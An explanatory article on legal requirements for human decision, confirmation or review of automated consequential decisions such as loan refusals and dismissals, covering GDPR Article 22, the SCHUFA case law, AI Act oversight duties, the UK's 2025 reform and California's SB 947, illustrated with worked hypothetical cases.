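# Human Override Requirements for Automated Consequential Decisions

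## What is a human override requirement, and what is it meant to achieve?

A human override requirement is a rule that a person must decide, confirm, or be able to review and reverse an automated decision. Lawmakers and courts have applied such rules to decisions about credit, work, welfare benefits and criminal sentences, among others, and the European Union has had one in its data protection law since 1995. Such rules are now common. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a survey that found more than forty government policies calling for some human involvement in algorithmic decisions. "Algorithm" here includes anything from a two-variable formula on a sheet of paper to a machine-learning model whose designers cannot explain its output.

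The requirements mostly concern consequential decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan, dismissing a worker or denying treatment. This definition follows the wording of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, quote two examples from the GDPR's preamble: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human involved. A film recommendation does not count as consequential. Many cases, such as a lower credit limit or a worse shift pattern, are borderline, and no definition settles them in advance.

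A solely automated decision is one in which no person has a real influence on the outcome in the individual case. People shape every automated system by choosing the data, picking the inputs and setting the cut-off score; "it's humans all the way down", as Crootof and colleagues put it. But a refusal is still solely automated if nobody weighed the particular applicant's case. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on European data protection law, equates "solely" automated with the absence of meaningful human intervention, so a decision remains solely automated when a clerk approves every output unread.

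A decision aid gives a person a prediction or recommendation to consider when making their own decision. The same program can be a decision aid in one office and effectively make the decisions in another, depending on how people use it. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) recounts the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after citing his results on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The state's supreme court accepted this use of the scores because other factors supported the sentence and the scores were not "determinative".

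Lawyers use the term "meaningful human review" to distinguish a real review from one where someone only signs off. It means review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. This definition does not require the review to improve decisions. *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*, a set of slides from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU authority, uses a stricter definition, under which oversight is meaningful if it is active and improves the quality of the decisions. By that definition, a careful, well-informed reviewer who makes the decisions slightly worse has not provided meaningful oversight. This test is hard to apply because nobody can know whether a review was meaningful until someone has measured the results, but it does not assume that review is beneficial.

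### Where the person stands

Override requirements are easiest to classify by when a person can act and what they can act on, because not all writers define terms such as "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" the same way. Most of the rules fit one of four arrangements, and a single hypothetical loan application can illustrate all four.

Ana asks her bank for a 12,000 euro loan to replace a delivery van. The bank's scoring rule uses her income, debts, payment history and years in business. It puts her chance of default at 9 per cent, and the bank lends only when that chance is below 6 per cent. But her file still lists a debt she paid off last month, and it has no field for the delivery contract she signed last week, which will raise her income by a third.

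Under the most demanding arrangement, a person must decide and the system may only advise. A loan officer receives Ana's application and the 9 per cent estimate before any decision is made. He can read the whole file, telephone Ana, ask for bank statements, and then lend, refuse or offer a smaller sum. If he asks the right questions, he learns about both the repaid debt and the new contract. This takes staff time on every application, even the easy ones.

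A cheaper arrangement lets the system draft the decision and holds it back until a person confirms it. The officer opens a queue of proposed refusals. On Ana's he sees the score, perhaps the main reasons for it, and two buttons, one to approve the refusal and one to block it and send the application for a fresh assessment. Ana doesn't yet know about the refusal and has had no chance to respond, so the officer sees roughly what the system saw. He could learn about the repaid debt by calling the other lender, but the contract is not in the file. As in the advisory arrangement, a person acts before the decision takes effect, but here the officer starts from a drafted refusal instead of an application that is still undecided.

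Review on request happens after the decision has taken effect. The system refuses Ana within seconds, so she doesn't get the loan for her van. A notice tells her that she may ask for a person to review the decision. If she does, a reviewer sees the original file, the score and whatever she sends in (here a receipt for the debt and a copy of the contract) and can reverse the refusal. Lazcoz and de Hert see this kind of review as a means of securing the right to contest the decision. They also report two objections from Reuben Binns, another writer on automated decisions. First, the burden of seeking review falls on the applicant, and people who are already better off can bear it more easily. Second, review on request reveals only wrongful refusals, because applicants who were wrongly approved have no reason to complain.

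Finally, a supervisor may oversee the whole system by watching a screen of totals, such as the number of refusals that day, the grounds for them, and how the figures compare with last month. The supervisor can disregard or reverse an output, send a class of applications to loan officers, or stop the system. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires powers of this sort for high-risk systems. If the debt register has stopped recording repayments, the supervisor may notice a jump in refusals and halt the system before it reaches the next thousand applicants. This doesn't help Ana unless someone reopens past cases.

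A person also needs enough time to intervene. Crootof and colleagues report that American regulators found sixteen instances in which Tesla's Autopilot software gave up control of the car less than one second before impact, leaving the driver with full authority over the car but no real chance to use it.

EDPS (2026) advises matching oversight to the risk, with formal and robust checks where a system is likely to put people's rights at high risk and lighter checks elsewhere. This helps determine how much checking a decision needs, but it doesn't explain what the checking is meant to achieve.

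### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers who require a human rarely state what they want the human to do. They list nine possible roles, some of which have little to do with the person affected, such as slowing a process down, protecting jobs, or showing that someone has acted on automation. For consequential decisions, the case for requiring a human depends mainly on four aims.

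The most familiar purpose of an override requirement is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that, with no human involvement, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they did not reply. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The difference supports adding a person to a very bad system, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44 per cent error rate suggests that the reviewers were not very reliable either.

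A separate aim of human override is to take account of facts the system lacks, even when it has made no mistake with the information it has. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a tool estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if needed. That estimate doesn't hold for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a physician who knows the patient can adjust for this. Ana's contract is also a fact the system lacks, whereas her repaid debt is an error in the record. A reviewer can find bad data by checking records, but the person affected is usually the one who knows the missing fact, so the override process needs to give them a chance to speak.

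One purpose of a human override requirement is to make somebody answerable for the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert think people usually forget this purpose, which they trace to a 1992 European Commission draft. The draft warned that a decision-maker might give too much weight to the seemingly objective output of sophisticated software and so abdicate his own responsibilities. Naming a responsible person can guard against that, provided the person has real control. Without that control, whoever is closest to the decision gets the blame. Crootof and colleagues use M.C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision, shielding the people who designed, bought and deployed the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises a similar concern about British and European law. It argues that set-ups with a human reviewer often fail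 for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should not make the reviewer a scapegoat.

Another aim is to respect the person affected. The strong version of this argument holds that letting a machine decide an important matter treats someone as an object, and that only a human decision-maker can put this right, however accurate the machine may be. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite". In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues think is perhaps more palatable, the human shows respect by giving reasons, listening, and letting the person influence the result. This version is easier to defend, but it makes the human replaceable in principle. If a clear letter and a well-designed form gave Ana the same reasons and the same influence, respect would no longer require a human reviewer.

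The four arrangements do very different amounts for each aim in Ana's case.

| Arrangement | Correcting errors | Hearing missing facts | Fixing responsibility | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides, the system advises | Good, if the officer checks the file | Good, if the officer talks to Ana | Clear: the officer decided | Strong, if Ana gets a hearing |
| A person confirms | Possible, if the officer looks beyond the screen | Poor: Ana has not yet spoken | Clear on paper, hollow if the officer cannot question the score | Weak: Ana never deals with the officer |
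| Review on request | Only for refusals that someone contests | Strong | Divided between the bank's system and the reviewer | Strong for those who ask |
| A supervisor over the system | Strong for faults that recur across many cases | None | Clear for the system, unclear for Ana's refusal | Weak |

The aims also require different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who explains the decision needs to understand how the system reached it but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, doesn't need the power to change it. A person who is there to take the blame only has to be present. A bank can therefore appoint someone who serves one aim but not another. A sympathetic employee who telephones Ana, listens and explains the refusal treats her decently but doesn't correct any errors. An analyst who spends the night checking refusals against the debt register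 may correct many errors, but Ana will never learn that a person was involved. Sometimes the aims conflict, as when the law requires a human for the sake of dignity and that person makes the decisions less accurate. Crootof and colleagues call that trade "debatably worthwhile".

### Prediction by rule and prediction by judgement

The decision to refuse Ana a loan combines a prediction that she has a 9 per cent chance of defaulting with a policy of lending only when that chance is below 6 per cent. An officer who lends to her because he finds a 9 per cent risk acceptable disagrees with the policy. If he lends because he thinks her risk is closer to 4 per cent, he disagrees with the prediction and has probably used a different method to make his own.

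Statistical prediction, also called mechanical or actuarial prediction, combines data by a fixed rule or formula. Clinical judgement combines them informally, in an expert's head. Clinical judgement in this sense can come from experts in any profession, including loan officers, parole boards and hiring managers. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes a study, published by Sarbin in 1943, that compared the two methods for predicting the first-quarter grades of 162 college freshmen. The formula used a student's high school rank and college aptitude test score. The university's counsellors had both of these, as well as an interview, tests of achievement, vocation and personality, and their own impressions of the student. The formula was slightly more accurate in this early study, and many similar comparisons followed.

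An override occurs when a person departs from what the system recommended or decided in a particular case. Usually, clinical judgement replaces statistical prediction. But if the officer deletes Ana's repaid debt and runs the formula again, only the input has changed, and the formula still makes the prediction. Her new contract is harder to handle because the formula has no input for it, so the officer must decide for himself how much it counts.

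The officer is even worse off if the score arrives without reasons. *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that a decision-maker who cannot see the reasons for a prediction cannot give it the right weight, even if he is free to disagree with it, and that human supervision therefore cannot make up for an unfit tool. If Ana's officer could not rerun the formula, he would know that her debt is gone but not whether it had added four percentage points to her estimate or a tenth of a point.

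### How a reviewer can go wrong

A reviewer can uphold a wrong output or reverse a right one. Banks can detect the second error more easily. If a loan officer overturns a correct refusal and the borrower defaults, the default appears in the accounts a year later with the officer's name beside it. If he upholds the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid, no record will ever show the mistake, because the applicant never gets a loan to repay.

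Suppose a bank's rule decides 1,000 applications and gets 850 right. A reviewer overrides 100 of the decisions, correcting 40 mistakes but reversing 60 correct decisions. The bank now has 850 + 40 − 60 = 830 right decisions, fewer than it had before the review. For yes-or-no decisions where all mistakes are equally harmful, review improves the results only if more than half of the overrides fall on wrong decisions. That is hard to achieve when the rule is wrong 15 per cent of the time, because a reviewer who picked cases at random would find a mistake in only 15 of every 100. The threshold changes if some mistakes matter more than others. If correcting a wrongful refusal is worth three times what the bank loses by overturning a correct one, review helps as long as more than a quarter of the overturned refusals were mistakes.

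Suppose the reviewer, judging the same 1,000 applications alone, would get 750 right. If he overrides the rule whenever they disagree, the final decisions are his, and accuracy falls from 85 to 75 per cent. If he always defers, accuracy stays at 85 per cent and the bank pays for a review that corrects no errors. To do better than the rule, he has to override it mostly when he is right. A law might accept some loss of accuracy to give applicants a hearing or make someone answerable for the outcome. But if the law is meant to correct errors, it may give the final say to someone who predicts less well than the rule, and any gain in accuracy then depends on how well he can tell when he is right.

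## When do European and British laws require a person to decide or review?

Under European data protection law, whether a person must be involved depends on how an organisation reached a decision and how seriously it affects someone, not on whether a human reviewer would predict better than the system. The main EU rules are Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, and the human oversight provisions of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which do not apply yet. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 with a looser rule in February 2026. In both versions of the GDPR, the duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data.

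### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The wording left it unclear whether people had to claim this right or controllers had to respect it unasked. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so a controller can breach it even if no one has objected.

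The prohibition applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Legal effects are easier to recognise, because a decision that ends a contract or refuses a housing benefit changes someone's legal position. Refusing a loan usually doesn't, since nobody is entitled to one, but it can hurt the applicant just as much. The 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, known as WP251, give further examples of decisions with similarly significant effects, including those that deny someone a job, a university place or medical care.

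Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a controller, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Banks and employers would most like to rely on the contract exception, but it can be hard to show that automation is "necessary". Under the WP251 guidelines, a controller cannot call automation necessary if an equally effective and less intrusive method exists, but the number of cases can make human involvement impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. A bank saves money by refusing Ana within seconds, but banks lent for a long time without being able to decide that fast, so it is debatable whether the automation is necessary or only convenient.

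Under the GDPR, people must give consent freely, and an applicant who cannot get a loan without agreeing to an automated decision has little freedom to refuse. A bank that wants to rely on consent should therefore offer a decision by a loan officer as an alternative.

A controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must provide safeguards under Article 22(3), including at least the rights to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Where a national law authorises the automated decision, that law must set out the safeguards, and the CJEU held in SCHUFA that they must include the same three rights. In each case, the person has to request the review. The controller normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about the request, or three months if the matter is complex, and Article 22 does not suspend the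 decision in the meantime.

Article 22(4) restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to its use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the controller must take suitable measures to protect the person. A life insurer that prices policies automatically from medical records therefore can't rely on the contract alone.

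So a person must take part before the decision only if none of the exceptions applies. Some narrower EU laws go further. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Its Article 10 requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end their account or contract. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. It would not help Ana, because she is borrowing for her business.

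### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if an organisation could buy an automated judgement and have an employee act on it. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells banks and other firms scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what it held about her and demanded that it erase data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

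The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. To assess the score's effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumers "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, regardless of who issues the refusal.

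The stronger part of the reasoning is that splitting the work between two companies would otherwise leave the applicant with a right that nobody could fulfil. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it calculated her score. The bank would have to explain this if its refusal was automated, but could not, because lenders generally don't know the agency's method.

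Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, found it less clear that a score is a decision and noted that the CJEU relied heavily on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice. The CJEU gave no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and a later court that found lenders weighing scores against bank statements and interviews could reach a different result without contradicting the judgment.

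The ruling made credit scoring of this kind subject to the prohibition, so it is lawful only under an exception. The Wiesbaden court thought only one national law, a provision of the German Federal Data Protection Act, could authorise SCHUFA's scores. It had serious doubts, partly because the provision regulated how firms use scores and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether the provision could authorise the scores.

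### What the person may learn about the decision

Someone who wants to contest a score needs to know what went into it. The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but a preamble only guides interpretation, and Article 22(3) does not list that right among its safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but for years it was unclear how much that covered.

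The CJEU ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), also known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe, in a form the person can follow, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result.

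The CJEU suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may satisfy this requirement. Providing the formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation would not, because most people could not use either. Ana might be told that without the repaid debt, her estimated chance of default would have been 5 per cent instead of 9. She and a reviewer who cannot rerun the formula would then both know that the debt alone had led to the refusal.

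A company can't refuse to give an explanation just because it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. SCHUFA had cited trade secrecy when it refused OQ an explanation.

### A scoring agency, a lender and one refused loan

Suppose Ana's bank now buys a score from an agency instead of calculating its own estimate. The agency rates her at 41 out of 100, partly because its file still shows the debt she has repaid. The bank's computer refuses applicants who score below 50. Of the last 1,000 such applicants, 970 got no loan, and the other 30 got one after asking for a review. On these figures, the bank draws strongly on the score, and both companies have made an automated decision about Ana.

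| | Scoring agency | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| The automated decision | The score of 41 | The refusal |
| Exception it might rely on | A law that authorises scoring, or Ana's explicit consent | Necessity for the loan contract, or Ana's explicit consent |
| Explanation it owes | How it used her data to reach 41 | How it used the score and any other data to refuse her |
| Human intervention it owes | Someone who can recheck and change the score | Someone who can reverse the refusal |
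| The repaid debt | Correct the record and inform the bank | Reconsider the refusal if Ana contests it |
| The new delivery contract | Little it can do if the score has no place for it | Hear Ana and weigh the contract |

An agency might also try to use the contract exception. Ana has no contract with the agency, but Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could be the bank. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle this, because the Wiesbaden court had asked about authorisation by national law.

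Each company's duty covers one of the two problems with Ana's application. The agency can correct the debt but can't judge a delivery contract. The bank can consider the contract, but it doesn't know how much the debt lowered her score, so if its reviewer sees only the number 41, Ana may have to approach both companies to get a complete review.

Now suppose the bank employs loan officers who read every file, telephone applicants and lend to 300 of every 1,000 people with scores below 50. The refusal is no longer solely automated, and the agency has a good argument that the bank doesn't draw strongly on its score. A loan officer hears Ana's case before deciding, but if the officer refuses her, Article 22 gives her no right to have a second person review the refusal. She also loses the right to information about the logic of the score, although she can still see her data and have mistakes corrected.

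The hard case between these two is when officers read every file but still refuse 970 of 1,000 low scorers. The bank can argue that people made the decisions, but Ana can point to the banks in the SCHUFA case, which followed the score almost every time.

### What regulators accept as human involvement

Under the WP251 guidelines, a token review does not count as human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, an article by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes their warning that a controller cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The GDPR also requires a written risk analysis, called a data protection impact assessment, for high-risk uses of data, and controllers must record in it how far a person is involved in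 the decision and at what stage.

The AEPD turns this into four questions for an organisation to ask about a reviewer. One is whether the reviewer's job includes the power to change the outcome. The AEPD gives the example of a prisoner who applies for parole with a report containing an algorithmic prediction of reoffending. A prison officer handles the case but can't change the prediction or the judge's decision, so his involvement makes no difference under Article 22.

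The reviewer must also have the training to judge the decision and the system that produced it. For example, a health professional in the relevant specialty must review an automated diagnosis. General competence may not be enough, because the reviewer also has to know the peculiarities of the cases under review.

A reviewer's independence is harder to check from outside. The AEPD mentions employers who have paid for a system and don't want staff to question it, limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, and penalties for disputing them. It also warns that reviewers may defer to the system as an authority. It recommends continuous checks on the review process and, in some cases, more than one reviewer.

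Finally, the reviewer needs a chance to intervene before the decision takes effect, the relevant information, usable software and enough time. The AEPD imagines a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. That is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour shift, which isn't feasible however much authority or training the reviewer has.

These tests examine the conditions of review, which an organisation can arrange in advance. They don't measure whether people working under good conditions notice errors, an empirical question that the EDPS took up in a 2025 report. Regulators cannot use the override rate alone to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, because if a system is right in 97 of 100 cases, a careful reviewer should also agree with it almost every time. An auditor could learn more by adding known errors to the queue and counting how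 many the reviewer catches.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 regulates decisions about people, while the AI Act regulates systems. The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Its oversight rules cover high-risk systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits, and AI safety components in certain products. A system that only executes rules written entirely by people does not count as AI under the Act. The Act may therefore not cover a bank's hand-made points table, even though Article 22 may cover decisions based on it.

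Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch its operation for anomalies and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong;
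- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to use these powers in each case. A bank could let its system refuse Ana without an officer seeing her file and still comply, provided that a supervisor could step in. Whether the refusal was lawful would then depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies alongside the AI Act.

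The exception is remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's preamble adds that one of the two may be the operator, and that recording both checks automatically in the system's logs can be enough. Systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates, are exempt. EU or national law may waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which can remove it from some of the settings where a false match would do the most harm.

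Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The bank would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It would also have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it had reason to think the system posed a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it would have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people like Ana that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

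Ana could then use Article 86, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. It applies when a deployer bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on such a system's output, and the person considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so Article 86 would help Ana if a loan officer really decided and her special right to information under the GDPR no longer applied. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Ana would get her explanation from the bank, which may still know little about how the agency calculated the score.

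None of this binds Ana's bank yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them. The Council, which represents the member states, held its final vote on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026), and the change took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it presumably has little effect until the rules that classify those systems apply.

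### The proposal to change Article 22

A second EU reform, proposed by the European Commission in November 2025, would reword Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this rewording moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This change would have the larger practical effect, because it would remove the main argument against automatic loan refusals by banks that also employ loan officers.

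The Council has moved back and forth on changing Article 22. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) supported a Council text that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A later draft dated 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its preamble includes the Commission's point that, for contracts, a controller may automate a decision even if a human could take it.

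The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), does not list Article 22 among the GDPR changes, but a summary could easily leave out a sentence in the preamble. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that, and Article 22 remains as the EU adopted it in 2016 until they produce a law.

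### The United Kingdom after the 2025 reform

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) reports that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. A British controller may now make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects without meeting one of Article 22's three exceptions, as long as it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data and provides safeguards.

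Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts into statute a test EU regulators had developed in guidelines. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Credit scoring is profiling, so a lender whose officer sees little beyond the score will find it harder to show that the officer's involvement was meaningful.

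The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data. Under Article 22B, a controller may use health data or another special category of data in a solely automated decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Article 22B also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground that lets controllers use data for listed purposes, such as preventing crime, without weighing their interests against the person's.

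Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the controller must give people information about the automated decisions it has taken about them, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Ana's rights after an automatic refusal would therefore be much the same in Leeds as in Lyon, though British law has a clearer duty to inform her. Unlike a British bank, a French bank has to show that automating the refusal was necessary or that another exception applies. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect, and to add detail to the safeguards.

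The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026). The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. The draft explains how to tell if a decision falls under Article 22A, when restrictions apply and which safeguards a controller must put in place. In June the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presented the text as a draft and kept the previous version, which describes a rule that no longer exists, available pending the final one.

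The ICO's older guidance on AI and data protection has similar tests to the Spanish ones for whether a reviewer's involvement is real. Reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and must weigh it alongside the input data and other factors. An ICO example, which the AEPD also uses, involves no human decision. A factory automatically monitors a worker's productivity and calculates the pay for each shift from the data.

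British law is unsettled on whether the scoring agency's score counts as a decision. The CJEU delivered the SCHUFA judgment after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it. If a court held that the score was not a decision, Ana could demand human intervention from the bank that refused her but not from the agency that gave her a score of 41.

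## When do laws in the United States and other countries require human review?

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 22 of the GDPR. States, industry regulators and courts have made their own rules, most of which cover one kind of decision. The rules differ most in what triggers the duty to involve a human: how heavily an organisation relied on a system, how much is at stake, whether the result was bad for the person affected, or whether that person asked for a review.

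### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to public and private employers. According to the enacted text, as reproduced on the legislative tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 947*, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer must disregard the output if nothing corroborates it, or if the reviewer decides that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer could still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

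The act doesn't define "primarily". Suppose a manager gives a productivity score 40 per cent of the weight and three other factors 20 per cent each. The score is the largest single factor but counts for less than half of the total, so a court could decide either way on whether the manager relied primarily on it. If the employer didn't rely primarily on the score, it doesn't owe the employee corroboration or notice. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026) predicts that the meaning of "primarily" will be the main dispute in early litigation.

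The burden of proof makes the gap harder for employers to exploit. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the act. But the clause is carelessly drafted. It first refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the act covers discipline and termination. "Deactivation", which usually means shutting a worker out of an app, is left over from an earlier version of the bill. An employer might argue that an ordinary dismissal doesn't shift the burden, though the same sentence later mentions termination.

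The act covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion. A summary for employers in National Law Review (2026) says this could include productivity scores, attendance analytics and customer ratings. The act excludes calculators, databases and datasets, among other things, but doesn't define "calculator". It probably covers analytics software that divides items by hours and marks the result "low", but presumably not a supervisor who does the same division on a pocket calculator. A formula fitted to past data, however short, would be hard to classify as a calculator because it derives from statistical modelling.

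### A warehouse worker dismissed on a productivity score

Ray picks orders in a California warehouse, where software logs every item he scans. Over 20 shifts of equal length, he averages 81 items an hour, and the software recommends dismissing anyone who averages below 85. On six of those shifts, his supervisor sent him to the bulky-goods aisle, where he picked 60 items an hour, about the usual speed there. On the other 14, he averaged 90. The software's figure is correct, since (6 × 60 + 14 × 90) / 20 = 81, but Ray is above the cut-off at his ordinary work.

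If the software sends the dismissal letter itself, the employer has violated the act. If a manager reads the software's recommendation and signs the letter, the employer may argue that it didn't rely solely on the software. But it would struggle to deny relying primarily on the software, so someone must corroborate the decision.

The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the data behind the score or with other relevant information, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. Ray could lose his job because either is allowed. A reviewer who adds up the scan log again will get 81 and may consider the decision corroborated. If she checks the shift roster instead, she will see the six bulky-goods shifts and should conclude that the score is misleading, and the employer must not then use it. Crowell & Moring say that rubber-stamping won't satisfy the act,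 but repeating a calculation is slightly more than that. A court would have to decide whether corroboration requires evidence independent of the score.

When the employer tells Ray he is dismissed, it must give him a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name someone to contact and tell him that the employer may not retaliate against him for using his rights. Ray can ask for a description of the data about him that the system used. But the act doesn't give him a hearing before the decision or a right to appeal it, and the contact person doesn't need to have the power to reinstate him. If the reviewer never looks at the roster, Ray's first chance to mention the bulky-goods aisle comes after he has lost his job.

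He also can't sue under the act for his lost wages. California's Labor Commissioner may investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief, and public prosecutors may bring civil actions. The penalty is $500 per violation, but a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. A critique in National Law Review (2026) says that employees can sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf under its Private Attorneys General Act, but that the remedies are too limited to protect workers well. The journal's summary for employers says only that employers may face attempts to bring such claims. A federal bill with a similar name would let workers sue for up to $20,000 per violation, but the critique describes it as unlikely to advance.

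Ray may have a better claim under California's 2021 warehouse quota law. It bars employers from punishing warehouse workers for missing quotas that the employers never disclosed or that workers could meet only by skipping breaks. SB 947 leaves that law in place.

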